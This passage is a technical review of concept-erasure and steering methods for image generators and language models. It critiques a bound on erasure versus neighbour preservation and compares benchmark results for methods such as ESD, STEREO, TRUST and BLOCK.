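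| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

The dog's five neighbours are all dogs. Similarly, mares, stallions and foals are horses, and they account for much of the horse's high score. Mares alone cover 0.78 of the horse points, while donkeys cover 0.41, zebras 0.30 and mules 0.22. The 0.81 figure is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to separate horses from donkeys.

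The absolute values also depend on the step and layer at which the researchers measure them. Castle scores 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, and between 0.00 and 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the targets changes less, and Wang and colleagues say their claims rely only on the ranking.

### The bound, step by step

The theorem needs four more quantities:

- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model draws the target. Wang and colleagues call an edit ε-robust if no prompt exceeds this probability.
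- γ measures concept preservation. It is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, with every concept counting equally.
- L limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change. If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability changes by at most L · d.
- Δ is the smallest distance by which the edit moves any activation in the target's region.

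The bound is

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. Afterwards it may do so with a probability of at most ε, so the probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε. Since it can change by no more than L per unit of distance, the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L. This gives a minimum value for Δ.
2. Other concepts' regions cover a share κ of the horse region. Prompts for those concepts whose activations fall in the overlap must move by at least Δ as well.
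3. If a share κ of all prompts about other concepts falls in the overlap, the average movement over these prompts is at least κ · Δ, which is at least κ · (1 − ε) / L.

The researchers estimate from several hundred pairs of prompts that L is about 0.174. If the edited model may still draw the target 5% of the time, the minimum movement is 0.95 / 0.174, or about 5.5. The average movement for other concepts would have to be at least 0.81 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 after erasing horses, but only about 1.5 after erasing castles. Allowing more leakage lowers the minimum, so a developer has to trade one goal for the other, and ε and γ can't both be zero if there is any overlap.

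### Gaps in the proof

Step 1 applies to prompts that produce horses. Step 2 extends its result to prompts about donkeys, which the reasoning in step 1 doesn't justify. A donkey prompt that never produces a horse already meets the requirement for robust erasure, so an edit could leave it unchanged.

By the definition of L, a prompt that never produces a horse must lie at least 1 / 0.174 ≈ 5.7 from one that always does, or the probability would change too fast between them. A donkey prompt only 2 away from a prompt that always produces a horse would have to produce one at least 65% of the time. Erasure would then have to move it by about 3.5 instead of 5.5. The required move gets smaller as the distance from the surest horse prompts grows.

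To fill the gap, the proof separately assumes that a robust edit moves every prompt whose activation lies in the target's region, whatever the prompt is about. It then extends this to the surrounding balls because movement varies continuously, but continuity only means that nearby points move by similar amounts. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since it requires donkey prompts in the horse region to move.

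To support the assumption, Wang and colleagues measured how far six fine-tuning methods moved activations when erasing horses. Every method moved the activations for pony, donkey and deer prompts further than those for castle and car prompts. This is good evidence of how these six methods behave, but it can't show that every possible method must do the same.

Step 3 has a different problem because the coefficient κ is a share of the target's region, while the average in γ is over prompts about everything else. Suppose the horse region has volume 10, all other regions together have volume 1,000, and the overlap has volume 8. Then κ is 0.8, but if prompts are spread evenly over the other regions, only 0.8% of them fall in the overlap.

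An appendix to the paper states the missing condition, "mass-volume regularity", which requires at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts to fall in the overlap. According to the paper, this holds when activations are spread roughly evenly over each region, but the example shows that an even spread doesn't guarantee it.

The condition also fails for the researchers' own vocabulary, which has 64 concepts besides the horse. Only seven of them are neighbours, and the researchers describe the horse's overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, the share would be 7/64, or 11% of the total, far below the required 81%. The share would be much smaller for a model with thousands of concepts. Averaging over neighbours alone would help, but the bound would then depend on the share of the neighbours' prompts that fall in the horse region,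 which κ doesn't measure.

Even a correct lower limit on movement would not guarantee any damage, because L sets only the maximum harm a given movement can do. In the paper's own results for ESD, erasing dogs moved the activations of the dog's neighbours by 235 on average, while erasing castles moved those of the castle's neighbours by 128. Yet the model kept 94% of its ability to draw the dog's neighbours and only 83% of its ability to draw the castle's.

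*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) had earlier used mutual information to derive a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving neutral pictures. If dogs are entangled with parks, it argues, removing the information about dogs also removes some of the information about them in the rest of the picture, which must distort neutral pictures. But a model could stop associating parks with dogs and still draw parks just as well.

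Wang and colleagues' bound depends on how the edit behaves, unlike the information bound for faces, so the evidence for an unavoidable trade-off between horses and donkeys is mainly experimental.

### Thirteen methods on the same model

Wang and colleagues applied the thirteen methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one of the five targets at a time. Two methods rewrite weights by formula, seven use fine-tuning, and four act during generation. For each target, the researchers generated pictures from four kinds of prompt:

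- Direct prompts name the target.
- Indirect prompts avoid its name but use words that often accompany it in captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for a horse.
- Neighbour prompts name one of the related concepts.
- Control prompts name something unrelated, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

CLIP then assigned each picture one of 65 labels. Erasure is the share of pictures from direct prompts that did not get the target's label. Indirect recovery is the share of pictures from indirect prompts that got the target's label, which measures leakage through context. Neighbour preservation is the share of neighbour pictures that were labelled correctly, relative to the original model. The table gives averages over the five targets.

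| Method | Where it acts | Erasure | Indirect recovery | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | Weights, by formula | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD, maximum | During generation | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
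| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method exceeded both 90% in erasure and 80% in neighbour preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most closely associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% erasure and 76.4% preservation. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but moving them by a few points wouldn't change the pattern. Methods that removed nearly all of the target also lost more than a quarter of the neighbours, while those that kept more than 80% of the neighbours still produced the target for roughly a fifth of the direct prompts.

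STEREO's erasure figure seems to be a mistake. The results for the individual targets are 100%, 99.5%, 100%, 93% and 100%, which average 98.5%. The correction makes little difference to the trade-off, but it matters for the comparison with SLD.

SLD did much better here than its reputation as a mild method suggests. At its maximum setting, it had the least leakage of all thirteen methods and preserved more than three times as many neighbours as STEREO. After STEREO's erasure was corrected to 98.5%, SLD was better on all three measures. Removing the target therefore can't require most of the damage STEREO does.

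SLD probably lets so little of the concept through because it acts on the image as it forms, regardless of the prompt's wording. At the maximum setting, it also subtracts the concept almost everywhere, which may be why it harms neighbouring concepts. The results cover only this setting, so they don't show whether a milder one would better balance removing the concept with preserving its neighbours.

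Acting during generation did not reliably make a method better or worse. SEOT, which alters the text embedding before it reaches the image network, preserved neighbouring concepts well but leaked more than any other method except SAeUron, which switches off selected internal features.

### Leakage through context

The indirect prompts reveal failures that direct prompts would miss. The original model drew a horse in 75.5% of pictures from indirect prompts. It still did so in 33.5% after ESD and in 38.5% after SEOT. STEREO reduced the share to 7.5%. STEREO first searches for invented words that bring the erased concept back, then trains the model not to draw the concept when prompted with them.

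SEOT had no visible effect on indirect prompts for dogs. The classifier found dogs in 27% of the pictures without any removal method and in 30% with SEOT, although SEOT removed dogs from 68% of the pictures made from direct prompts. Changing how the network processes the word "dog" evidently does little when the prompt implies a dog by mentioning a leash and a kennel.

Leakage of this kind isn't always a fault in the method. A jockey at a racetrack is normally on a horse, and a picture without the horse would look odd. An operator who wants to remove horses under every prompt has to accept that pictures of racing will get worse too. *Beyond Text Prompts*, which uses reference images as well as words to specify what to remove, describes the same weakness in earlier methods.

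*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also warns that reference images can lead a method to suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

### When a neighbour is also the target

The choice of neighbours makes the trade-off look worse than it is for some targets. After STEREO erased dogs, neighbour preservation fell to 1.8%, the lowest result in the main comparison, but the neighbours were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. An operator who wanted no dogs at all would want this result and would consider ESD's 94% preservation a failure.

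If a labrador counts as a dog, removing every dog and keeping labradors are plainly contradictory goals. The experiment avoids the contradiction only because CLIP assigns each picture a single label, so a picture labelled "labrador" doesn't count as a dog, even if the prompt asked for a dog. A method could therefore raise its erasure score by turning generic dogs into recognisable breeds.

Wang and colleagues checked the classifier on 500 pictures and found that it recognised 97% of the targets, with false alarms in 0.55% of cases. However, they tested each target only against the other four, so the check shows that CLIP can tell a horse from a castle, but not how well it can tell a horse from a mare or a donkey.

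### Does the damage follow the overlap?

With STEREO, neighbour preservation fell as the estimated κ rose, exactly in the predicted order, from 32.0% for castle to 27.6% for cat, 14.7% for horse, 13.8% for bear and 1.8% for dog. Other methods fit the prediction less well. ESD preserved the dog's neighbours best of all, though a quarter of the direct prompts for dogs still worked.

Some of the damage STEREO caused had little to do with overlap between concepts. After it erased horses, the model kept only 27% of its ability to draw the unrelated controls, such as cacti. This general damage partly explains why the model also lost its ability to draw donkeys.

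The researchers added five targets to fill the gap between castle and the four animals, and tested four methods on them. Average neighbour preservation fell steadily from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83). This is the predicted direction, but the effect is small, since the average loss rose only from 35% to 41% while the estimated overlap more than doubled. Weaker erasure of cars may hide part of the effect, since ESD removed 97.9% of snakes but only 60.5% of cars.

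A more direct test seems to support the formula. For each target, Wang and colleagues divided κ · (1 − ε) by the distance that STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. If STEREO met the bound exactly, this would give the same L for every target. The values all fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035.

But the theorem concerns a single layer, and they measured the movement in a later layer than the one they used for κ. Their appendix reports κ for the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these values, the same calculation gives results from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle. The apparent constant varies more than threefold, so the close agreement depends on combining two layers.

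The coefficient may still be useful as a rough warning before a developer tries to remove a concept. In the individual results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, only three combinations of method and target exceeded both 90% erasure and 80% preservation: SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Castle and snake were the two targets with the lowest estimated κ. SEOT removed 98% of castles and preserved 98% of their neighbours.

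### Newer image models

On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers tested only ESD and three targets.

| Target | Estimated κ on SDXL | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Preservation again falls as κ rises, which Wang and colleagues count as support. But cat and castle both exceed the two cut-offs that no method reached on average with the older model, despite considerable overlap. The researchers do not report indirect recovery for SDXL, so there could be leakage that these results don't show. Even so, the results suggest that strong erasure on direct prompts and good preservation can be achieved together for an entangled concept.

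Results were much worse on FLUX. ESD removed 78% of dogs, 83% of cats and 85% of castles, but neighbour preservation was only 35.6% to 40.5%. The controls stayed above 95%, so the damage was concentrated on related concepts, and it was almost as bad for castles as for dogs.

The estimate of κ doesn't work on FLUX, so it is unknown whether this damage follows κ. The model has no separate cross-attention layer to measure, and a substitute gave values near 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot. The estimated overlap in FLUX's text encoder was zero for all five original targets, so the entanglement in an image model need not come from its text encoder. Comparisons between the models also need some caution, because the researchers used different versions and settings of ESD for each.

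Wang and colleagues tested only the removal of objects. Operators most often want to remove harmful content, artistic styles or the identities of particular people, and the results may not carry over to these. Nudity, for example, has no obvious list of neighbours like the horse's, and the side effects of removing it could be larger or smaller than for any of the animals.

### Lynxes, tigers and kittens

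*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, an earlier benchmark that draws a more practical line between target and neighbour. It separates other names for the target from concepts that merely resemble it. When the target is a cat, erasure should also remove kittens and tabbies but leave lynxes, tigers and panthers. A picture of a kitten generated after erasure therefore counts as a failure in EraseBench but a success in the thirteen-method comparison.

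The researchers tested five methods on Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the animal named in the prompt after each method erased "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 75% | 94% | 42% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 68% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 12% | 27% | 15% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 45% |
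| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 74% | 99% | 77% |

Every method harmed pictures of lynxes, but by very different amounts. Receler, which adds small trained layers to the network to remove the concept, nearly eliminated them. The other four kept at least 69%. For tigers, the loss ranged from almost none with AdvUnlearn to nearly three quarters with Receler. No method affected pictures of houses or hot-air balloons.

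The cat and tiger columns alone make MACE look more successful than it was. It removed cats about as well as Receler and preserved three times as many tigers, but it still drew recognisable kittens for 31% of the prompts that asked for one, compared with 2% for Receler. AdvUnlearn preserved tigers best but left 87% of kittens. Receler was the only method that removed cats under both names, but it also did by far the most harm to other felines.

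These scores record only whether CLIP recognises the animal, so a lynx with a misplaced leg may still count as a lynx. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with three methods and used a model trained on human judgements to score the images for visible distortions. The score, where higher is better, fell from 87.7 without removal to between 72.4 and 74.6. UCE scored lowest, though it preserved recognisable animals comparatively well. In a small study, eleven people comparing pairs of pictures also judged the original model's images better than UCE's. The thirteen-method comparison, which uses CLIP to measure neighbour preservation, therefore probably misses some of the damage.

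EraseBench also covers artistic styles. Erasing one artist lowered CLIP's accuracy for similar artists from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler. For nudity and other sensitive concepts, Amara and colleagues report only a combined score for erasure and preservation, so readers can't tell how well a method did on each.

### Protecting the neighbours

One remedy is to give the method a list of concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while gradually adding tigers, panthers and similar animals to this list. Images of the protected animals improved, though some distortions remained, and cats began to reappear as the list grew.

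This is stronger evidence than a comparison between methods because only the protected list changed. But it consists of example pictures without success rates, so it doesn't show how steep the trade-off is. Removing more of a concept doesn't always do more harm to related concepts, which suggests a way to ease the trade-off. In another experiment, erasing a concept together with its other names produced fewer distortions in related pictures than erasing the main name alone, with average scores of 78.3 and 71.9 respectively.

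Several methods from 2026 try to separate the features a target shares with neighbouring concepts from those that set it apart. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a method that edits only the part of the picture where the target appears must still decide which features there to keep. The paper therefore combines a localised edit with steps that protect neighbouring concepts.

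Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, make a similar change to the projection used in concept steering. Deleting the whole direction for "horse" also deletes the build that horses share with donkeys, so they compute a direction that accounts for a small set of concepts to keep, without retraining the model. They report that this preserves other concepts better and that its erasure is competitive with earlier methods. The operator still has to trade erasure against preservation by setting a single parameter.

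Removing a concept can also damage related concepts that look nothing like it. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found that existing methods often removed stars when erasing Van Gogh, and fresh water when erasing the tench, a freshwater fish. These links are at least partly learned associations, so more varied training data could weaken them.

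## Whether fine-tuning removes a concept or only avoids it

Most of the methods that damaged pictures of donkeys and lynxes change the model's weights. Researchers turned to these methods because users who have the weights can bypass steering, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Changing the weights also usually adds no computation when generating an image.

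Fine-tuning a model to remove a concept doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. If a fine-tuned model draws an empty field when prompted for a church, the training may have destroyed its ability to draw churches, or it may only have broken the connection between the word and the building. Researchers have often recovered concepts that developers had called erased.

### The Starry Night after Van Gogh

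Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran into this problem with an early fine-tuning method that overwrites the target concept with a broader one, called the anchor. The anchor is "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, and painting in general for Van Gogh's style.

The program generates 1,000 pictures from prompts for the anchor, adds noise to them, and trains the new model ε′ to reduce

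‖ε′(x_t, target prompt) − ε(x_t, anchor prompt)‖

The model learns to treat "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as if it were "a cute little cat". In theory ε is the original model, but in practice the researchers use the current state of the model they are training to avoid keeping two large networks in memory. Training takes about five minutes per concept.

On eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion copy a picture from its training data, the method reduced the share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%. But after the researchers had ablated Van Gogh's style, the model still produced *The Starry Night* from the painting's title. They could stop this by ablating the title as well, but only once they had noticed the problem. Pictures in the style of Monet also became slightly worse.

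The same paper also tested a cruder approach, which trains the model to make larger errors on pictures of the target concept. The pictures the model generated gradually turned into noise, and related concepts were harmed more.

### Two models of erasure

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of how an erasure method might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the method changes how a prompt guides generation, so the concept's name no longer steers the model towards the concept, though the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the method makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. The name still guides generation towards the concept, but the model produces the closest image it still can.

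Bayes' rule gives one way to picture the difference. For a picture x and a prompt c,

log p(x|c) = log p(x) + log p(c|x) − log p(c)

The term log p(x) measures how likely the model is to draw picture x without a prompt, and log p(c|x), which guidance amplifies, measures how well the picture fits prompt c. Avoidance changes log p(c|x), so another prompt may still lead to the concept. Removal lowers log p(x) for every picture that shows the concept, which makes the concept less likely under any prompt. In a real network the same weights determine both terms, so a method can easily do some of each.

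### Seven methods compared

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Ten were objects, such as a church, a parachute, a chainsaw and a golf ball, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

Of the seven methods they compared, UCE and RECE rewrite cross-attention weights by formula. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the image network more broadly. STEREO trains the model against invented words that bring the concept back. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on pictures of the target, much like the approach that Kumari and colleagues rejected. Task Vector first trains the model to draw the concept more readily, which changes its weights from θ to θ_tuned, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

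θ_new = θ − 1.75 · (θ_tuned − θ)

The tests fall into four groups. The first searches for inputs that still produce the concept. The second supplies visual context, either a picture with its middle missing or one the original model has partly generated. The third adds extra noise during generation to explore a wider range of pictures. The fourth tracks what the model generates in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

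The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised the other 12 concepts when the prompt named them.

| Method | Concept's name | Input search | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Other 12 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
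| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods succeeded when tested with the concept's name alone, but they differed on the other tests. The results for UCE and both versions of ESD fit avoidance, and gradient ascent fits removal best. RECE resisted one kind of input search well, but the 58.2% in the table and its results with partly generated images look much more like avoidance.

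STEREO resisted the input search, but when the original model had begun a picture of the concept, STEREO often finished it. Task Vector did better on that test, but it could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when the middle of the painting was missing.

The missing-middle test is less useful than the others. The blank square covers only about a fifth of the picture, so the classifier can often recognise the object from the rest, and its accuracy stayed above 60% for every method. Lu and colleagues therefore also used CLIP to score the filled-in part alone. By that measure, ESD-u (23.9) erased slightly more than gradient ascent (24.8), which doesn't fit the division into avoidance and removal.

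The images a model produces in place of a concept can suggest whether fine-tuning removed the concept or only taught the model to avoid it. As gradient ascent and Task Vector took effect, the model settled on one consistent replacement, which suggests removal. With ESD, the replacements varied, much like images generated without a prompt, which suggests avoidance. Lu and colleagues warn that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

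Greater resistance came with more damage to other concepts. The original model drew the 13 concepts recognisably about 78% of the time, judging by how it finished its own pictures. UCE lowered that rate by about 3 percentage points on the other concepts, while STEREO and gradient ascent lowered it by about 25, or roughly a third of the model's ability. This general damage can't explain the low recovery rates, though. If gradient ascent had only made the model a third worse at everything, the input search would have recovered far more than 0.6%.

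These losses are weak evidence about closely related concepts, because the "other" concepts for a church include chainsaws and golf balls, and only the three painters have much in common. Lu and colleagues conclude that removal tends to harm related concepts more than avoidance does, and they show damaged Picasso-style images from models in which gradient ascent and STEREO had erased Van Gogh. They did not measure this effect separately, but it would agree with the horse experiment, where STEREO preserved fewer neighbouring concepts than any other method.

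Even the label "removal" is based on failed attempts to find the concept. In some of Lu and colleagues' examples, extra noise made models generate a church again after the input search had failed to recover one. A developer who finds nothing with one kind of test therefore can't conclude that the concept is gone.

### Fine-tuning selected neurons

If removal harms other concepts because it changes too much of the network, a more selective method might do less harm. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TRUST, which came closest in the horse experiment to erasing the target concept while preserving others.

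The program generates a picture of the target and uses CLIP to score how well the picture matches the concept's name. It then calculates how much a small change to each cross-attention weight would alter the score. Weights whose influence exceeds the average by more than two standard deviations count as "concept neurons", and only these change in the next training step:

θ ← θ − α · M · ∇(R + P)

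Here M is 1 for the concept neurons and 0 for all other weights, α is the step size, R weakens the target, and P protects everything else. The program identifies the concept neurons again after each step because the set changes. An earlier method, SalUn, chooses its weights once at the start.

Mansi and colleagues offer two versions of the regulariser R. One penalises the number of concept neurons. A count gives no gradient for training, so the program presumably needs a smooth substitute that the published formula doesn't show. The other penalises the logarithm of how sensitive the predicted noise is to the weights. This second version is gentler and better suited to combinations of concepts, but the first is harder to defeat with adversarial prompts.

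The term P is the ordinary noise-prediction error on photographs of things other than the target. Without it, erasing dogs also damaged images of cats, but not of mountains or rocks. To check whether P protects only the concepts it includes, the researchers trained with 40 everyday concepts and tested on 40 others. The match between picture and prompt barely changed for either group. However, an average over 40 everyday concepts could easily hide damage to one or two that are closely related to the target.

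Another experiment shows why selecting neurons isn't enough by itself. When the researchers switched off the 23 neurons they had identified for Van Gogh without fine-tuning the model, his style disappeared, but unrelated pictures, such as a realistic one of a man, also got worse. When they switched off the 14 neurons for dogs, the model still drew dogs. Evidently, some of these neurons serve several concepts, and much of what the model has learned about dogs lies elsewhere in the network.

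Fine-tuning didn't fully separate Van Gogh's style from his subjects either. In images generated from 300 prompts for objects in his style, the style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183 and the object score from 0.933 to 0.817. Most of the drop in the object score came from roses, other flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted.

### Replacing one layer in newer models

TRUST was built for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and training large parts of a newer model takes much more compute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method that avoids most of this compute. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the text encoder's output passes through a small layer before it reaches the image network. BLOCK permanently replaces this layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the original layer but breaks its computation into many separate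 features.

For an input x, the transcoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)

y = W_dec · z + b_dec

TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so each word activates only 32 features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's contribution to the output. The transcoder is trained on 17,600 prompts and the original layer's outputs for them, without the image network.

To remove a concept, the program finds the features that the concept's name activates and uses a formula to rewrite their columns so that the name has the same effect as an empty prompt. Suppose the name activates feature 7 at strength 2, while the empty prompt activates feature 3 at strength 3. The program replaces column 7 with 1.5 times column 3. The name then contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 times column 3, the same as the empty prompt.

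By the same arithmetic, the method could also damage related concepts. If "donkey" also activates feature 7, at strength 1, the feature now adds 1.5 times column 3 instead of its original contribution. BLOCK leaves related concepts intact only to the extent that the transcoder represents them with different features.

The paper reports the share of pictures that do not show the removed concept. This measure is misleading for styles, because unedited FLUX shows the requested style only 31.8% of the time and so would score about 68%. The next table therefore gives the share of pictures that still show the concept and, for comparison, how often the classifier recognised other concepts of the same kind.

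| Model and target | Still shown: unedited | Still shown: UCE | Still shown: BLOCK | Others recognised: UCE | Others recognised: BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles | 62% | 38% | 30% | 62% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 94% | 16% | 32% | 82% | 93% |
| FLUX, styles | 32% | 33% | 11% | 35% | 36% |
| FLUX, objects | 95% | 13% | 7% | 82% | 97% |

UCE had no effect on styles in FLUX, despite its published score of 67%, while BLOCK cut them by about two thirds. BLOCK did best on objects in FLUX, where it removed nearly all of the target without measurable harm to other objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK left twice as many target objects as UCE but preserved other objects better.

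BLOCK also depends on what the transcoder has learned. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on only five of the ten styles, the removal score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 71% for those five and 53% for the other five. With no removal, the score would average about 38%, so removal was weak for the styles left out of training.

In these models, BLOCK has the advantage of changing the text information before it enters the image network and mixes with image information. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) warns that the models' layers keep mixing the two, so a concept suppressed in the image part may return from the text part. By Lu and colleagues' definitions, BLOCK is still avoidance, since it leaves the image network and everything it has learned about the concept unchanged.

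### Harmless parts, unwanted combination

Sometimes each concept is acceptable on its own and only the combination is a problem. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) call the task of removing only the combination "concept combination erasing" in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. In their example, the model should still draw children and wine, but not children drinking wine.

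The same theme can be worded in many ways, so a model that refuses "kids drink wine" may still draw boys drinking beer. Nie and colleagues have one language model write a graph of related combinations and their parts while another checks it for errors. They then train the image model on the whole graph.

The other difficulty is to separate the parts. Let D(p) be the difference between the noise predictions of the new and the original model for a prompt p, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to c_k, training reduces

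α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(c_k))

where α, between 0 and 1, balances the two goals. The first term shrinks as the predictions for the combination move away from the original ones. The second grows if the predictions for the parts move.

Early denoising steps matter because they determine the picture's structure. Training on the first quarter of the denoising process lowered the CLIP score for the combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, but lowered the score for their parts only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0. Leaving the parts out of the graph lowered the parts' score to 25.0.

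In another test, they erased 100 pairings of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch, training each method until the classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the pairing. With their method, the classifier still recognised the object in 93.7% of pictures that combined it with other styles, and the style in 92.2% of pictures of other objects. Both figures were 98.8% before erasure. With ESD, both fell below 50%. With SalUn, the figure was 91.6% for objects but only 42.8% for styles, so SalUn seems to have broken up the pairings mainly by damaging the style.

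Combination erasing can hardly be removal in Lu and colleagues' sense, because the model has to keep both concepts. A model that can draw children and wine separately can probably combine them into the unwanted scene, much as the models trained on coloured shapes drew combinations absent from their training data. The fine-tuning therefore has to keep blocking that scene.

### When to change the weights

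Fine-tuning is the better choice when the model must be taught the concept using external information, such as Geom-Erasing's new labels for watermarks. BLOCK wouldn't help with watermarks if the word "watermark" activates no relevant features.

A developer who publishes a model also needs a control built into the weights. Nie and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer erasure to guidance and image filters. Kumar and colleagues go further and call the change made by BLOCK non-removable. That claim is too strong for a model whose original weights are public, because users can keep the unedited version.

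The third reason is computing time. Mansi and colleagues report that their faster version takes 15 minutes of training on one A100, a common data-centre processor, and that generating an image afterwards takes about two seconds. SLD's extra noise prediction would add roughly one second to each image, so fine-tuning would save time overall after about 900 images. Changing the weights can also slow generation, though. BLOCK adds 0.6 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.4 on FLUX, after about an hour and a half of training for each model. An operator who wants the concept available to only some users also has to keep two versions of the model.

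Anyone who has the model's weights can undo any of these methods by training the concept back in, as Kumari and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. Mansi and colleagues retrained a model for 30 steps after TRUST had removed nudity from it, and the share of unsafe images rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. But TRUST needed 60 to 100 steps to remove the concept, and someone trying to restore it could train for more than 30.

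## Side effects of steering language models against bias and toxicity

Steering a language model away from biased or toxic text can have unintended effects, as steering image models can. Steering one kind of bias can change another, and steering against toxic language can change the subject of the text. It is less clear whether steering ever fails because a language model has no usable representation of the concept. Some steering vectors have little effect, but a plain request in the prompt often works where a vector doesn't.

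### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A steering vector built from contrasting examples needs someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate directions without labels, and people or programs label them afterwards. It is built like the transcoder that BLOCK uses on image models, but it learns to copy a model's activations instead of imitating a layer. In the form that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, training reduces the difference between the original activation x and its copy x̂, plus a penalty on the number of non-zero values in the wide middle layer z:

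‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖z‖₀

Each value in z is called a feature, and its column d in the decoding matrix is the direction it stands for. To steer with a feature, the program fixes its value at α, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to copy. Since decoding is linear, everything else cancels and the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − z_f) · d

where z_f is the feature's original value. Feature steering is therefore ordinary steering with a vector whose length depends on how active the feature already is. If the feature is at 3 and the operator fixes it at 100, the program adds 97 times d.

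### Steering one bias and moving another

Anthropic used this technique on its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. In an early demonstration, researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in its answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested whether steering with similar features could reduce social bias.

The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and politics from an autoencoder. The post gives its size as 34 million parameters, but that must be the number of features, because *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists a feature with the ID 24442848. The researchers tried steering strengths from −20 to 20 and checked the model's general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and PubMedQA. Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy for any feature. Beyond that range accuracy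 fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Within the safe range, the researchers measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Raising the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias.

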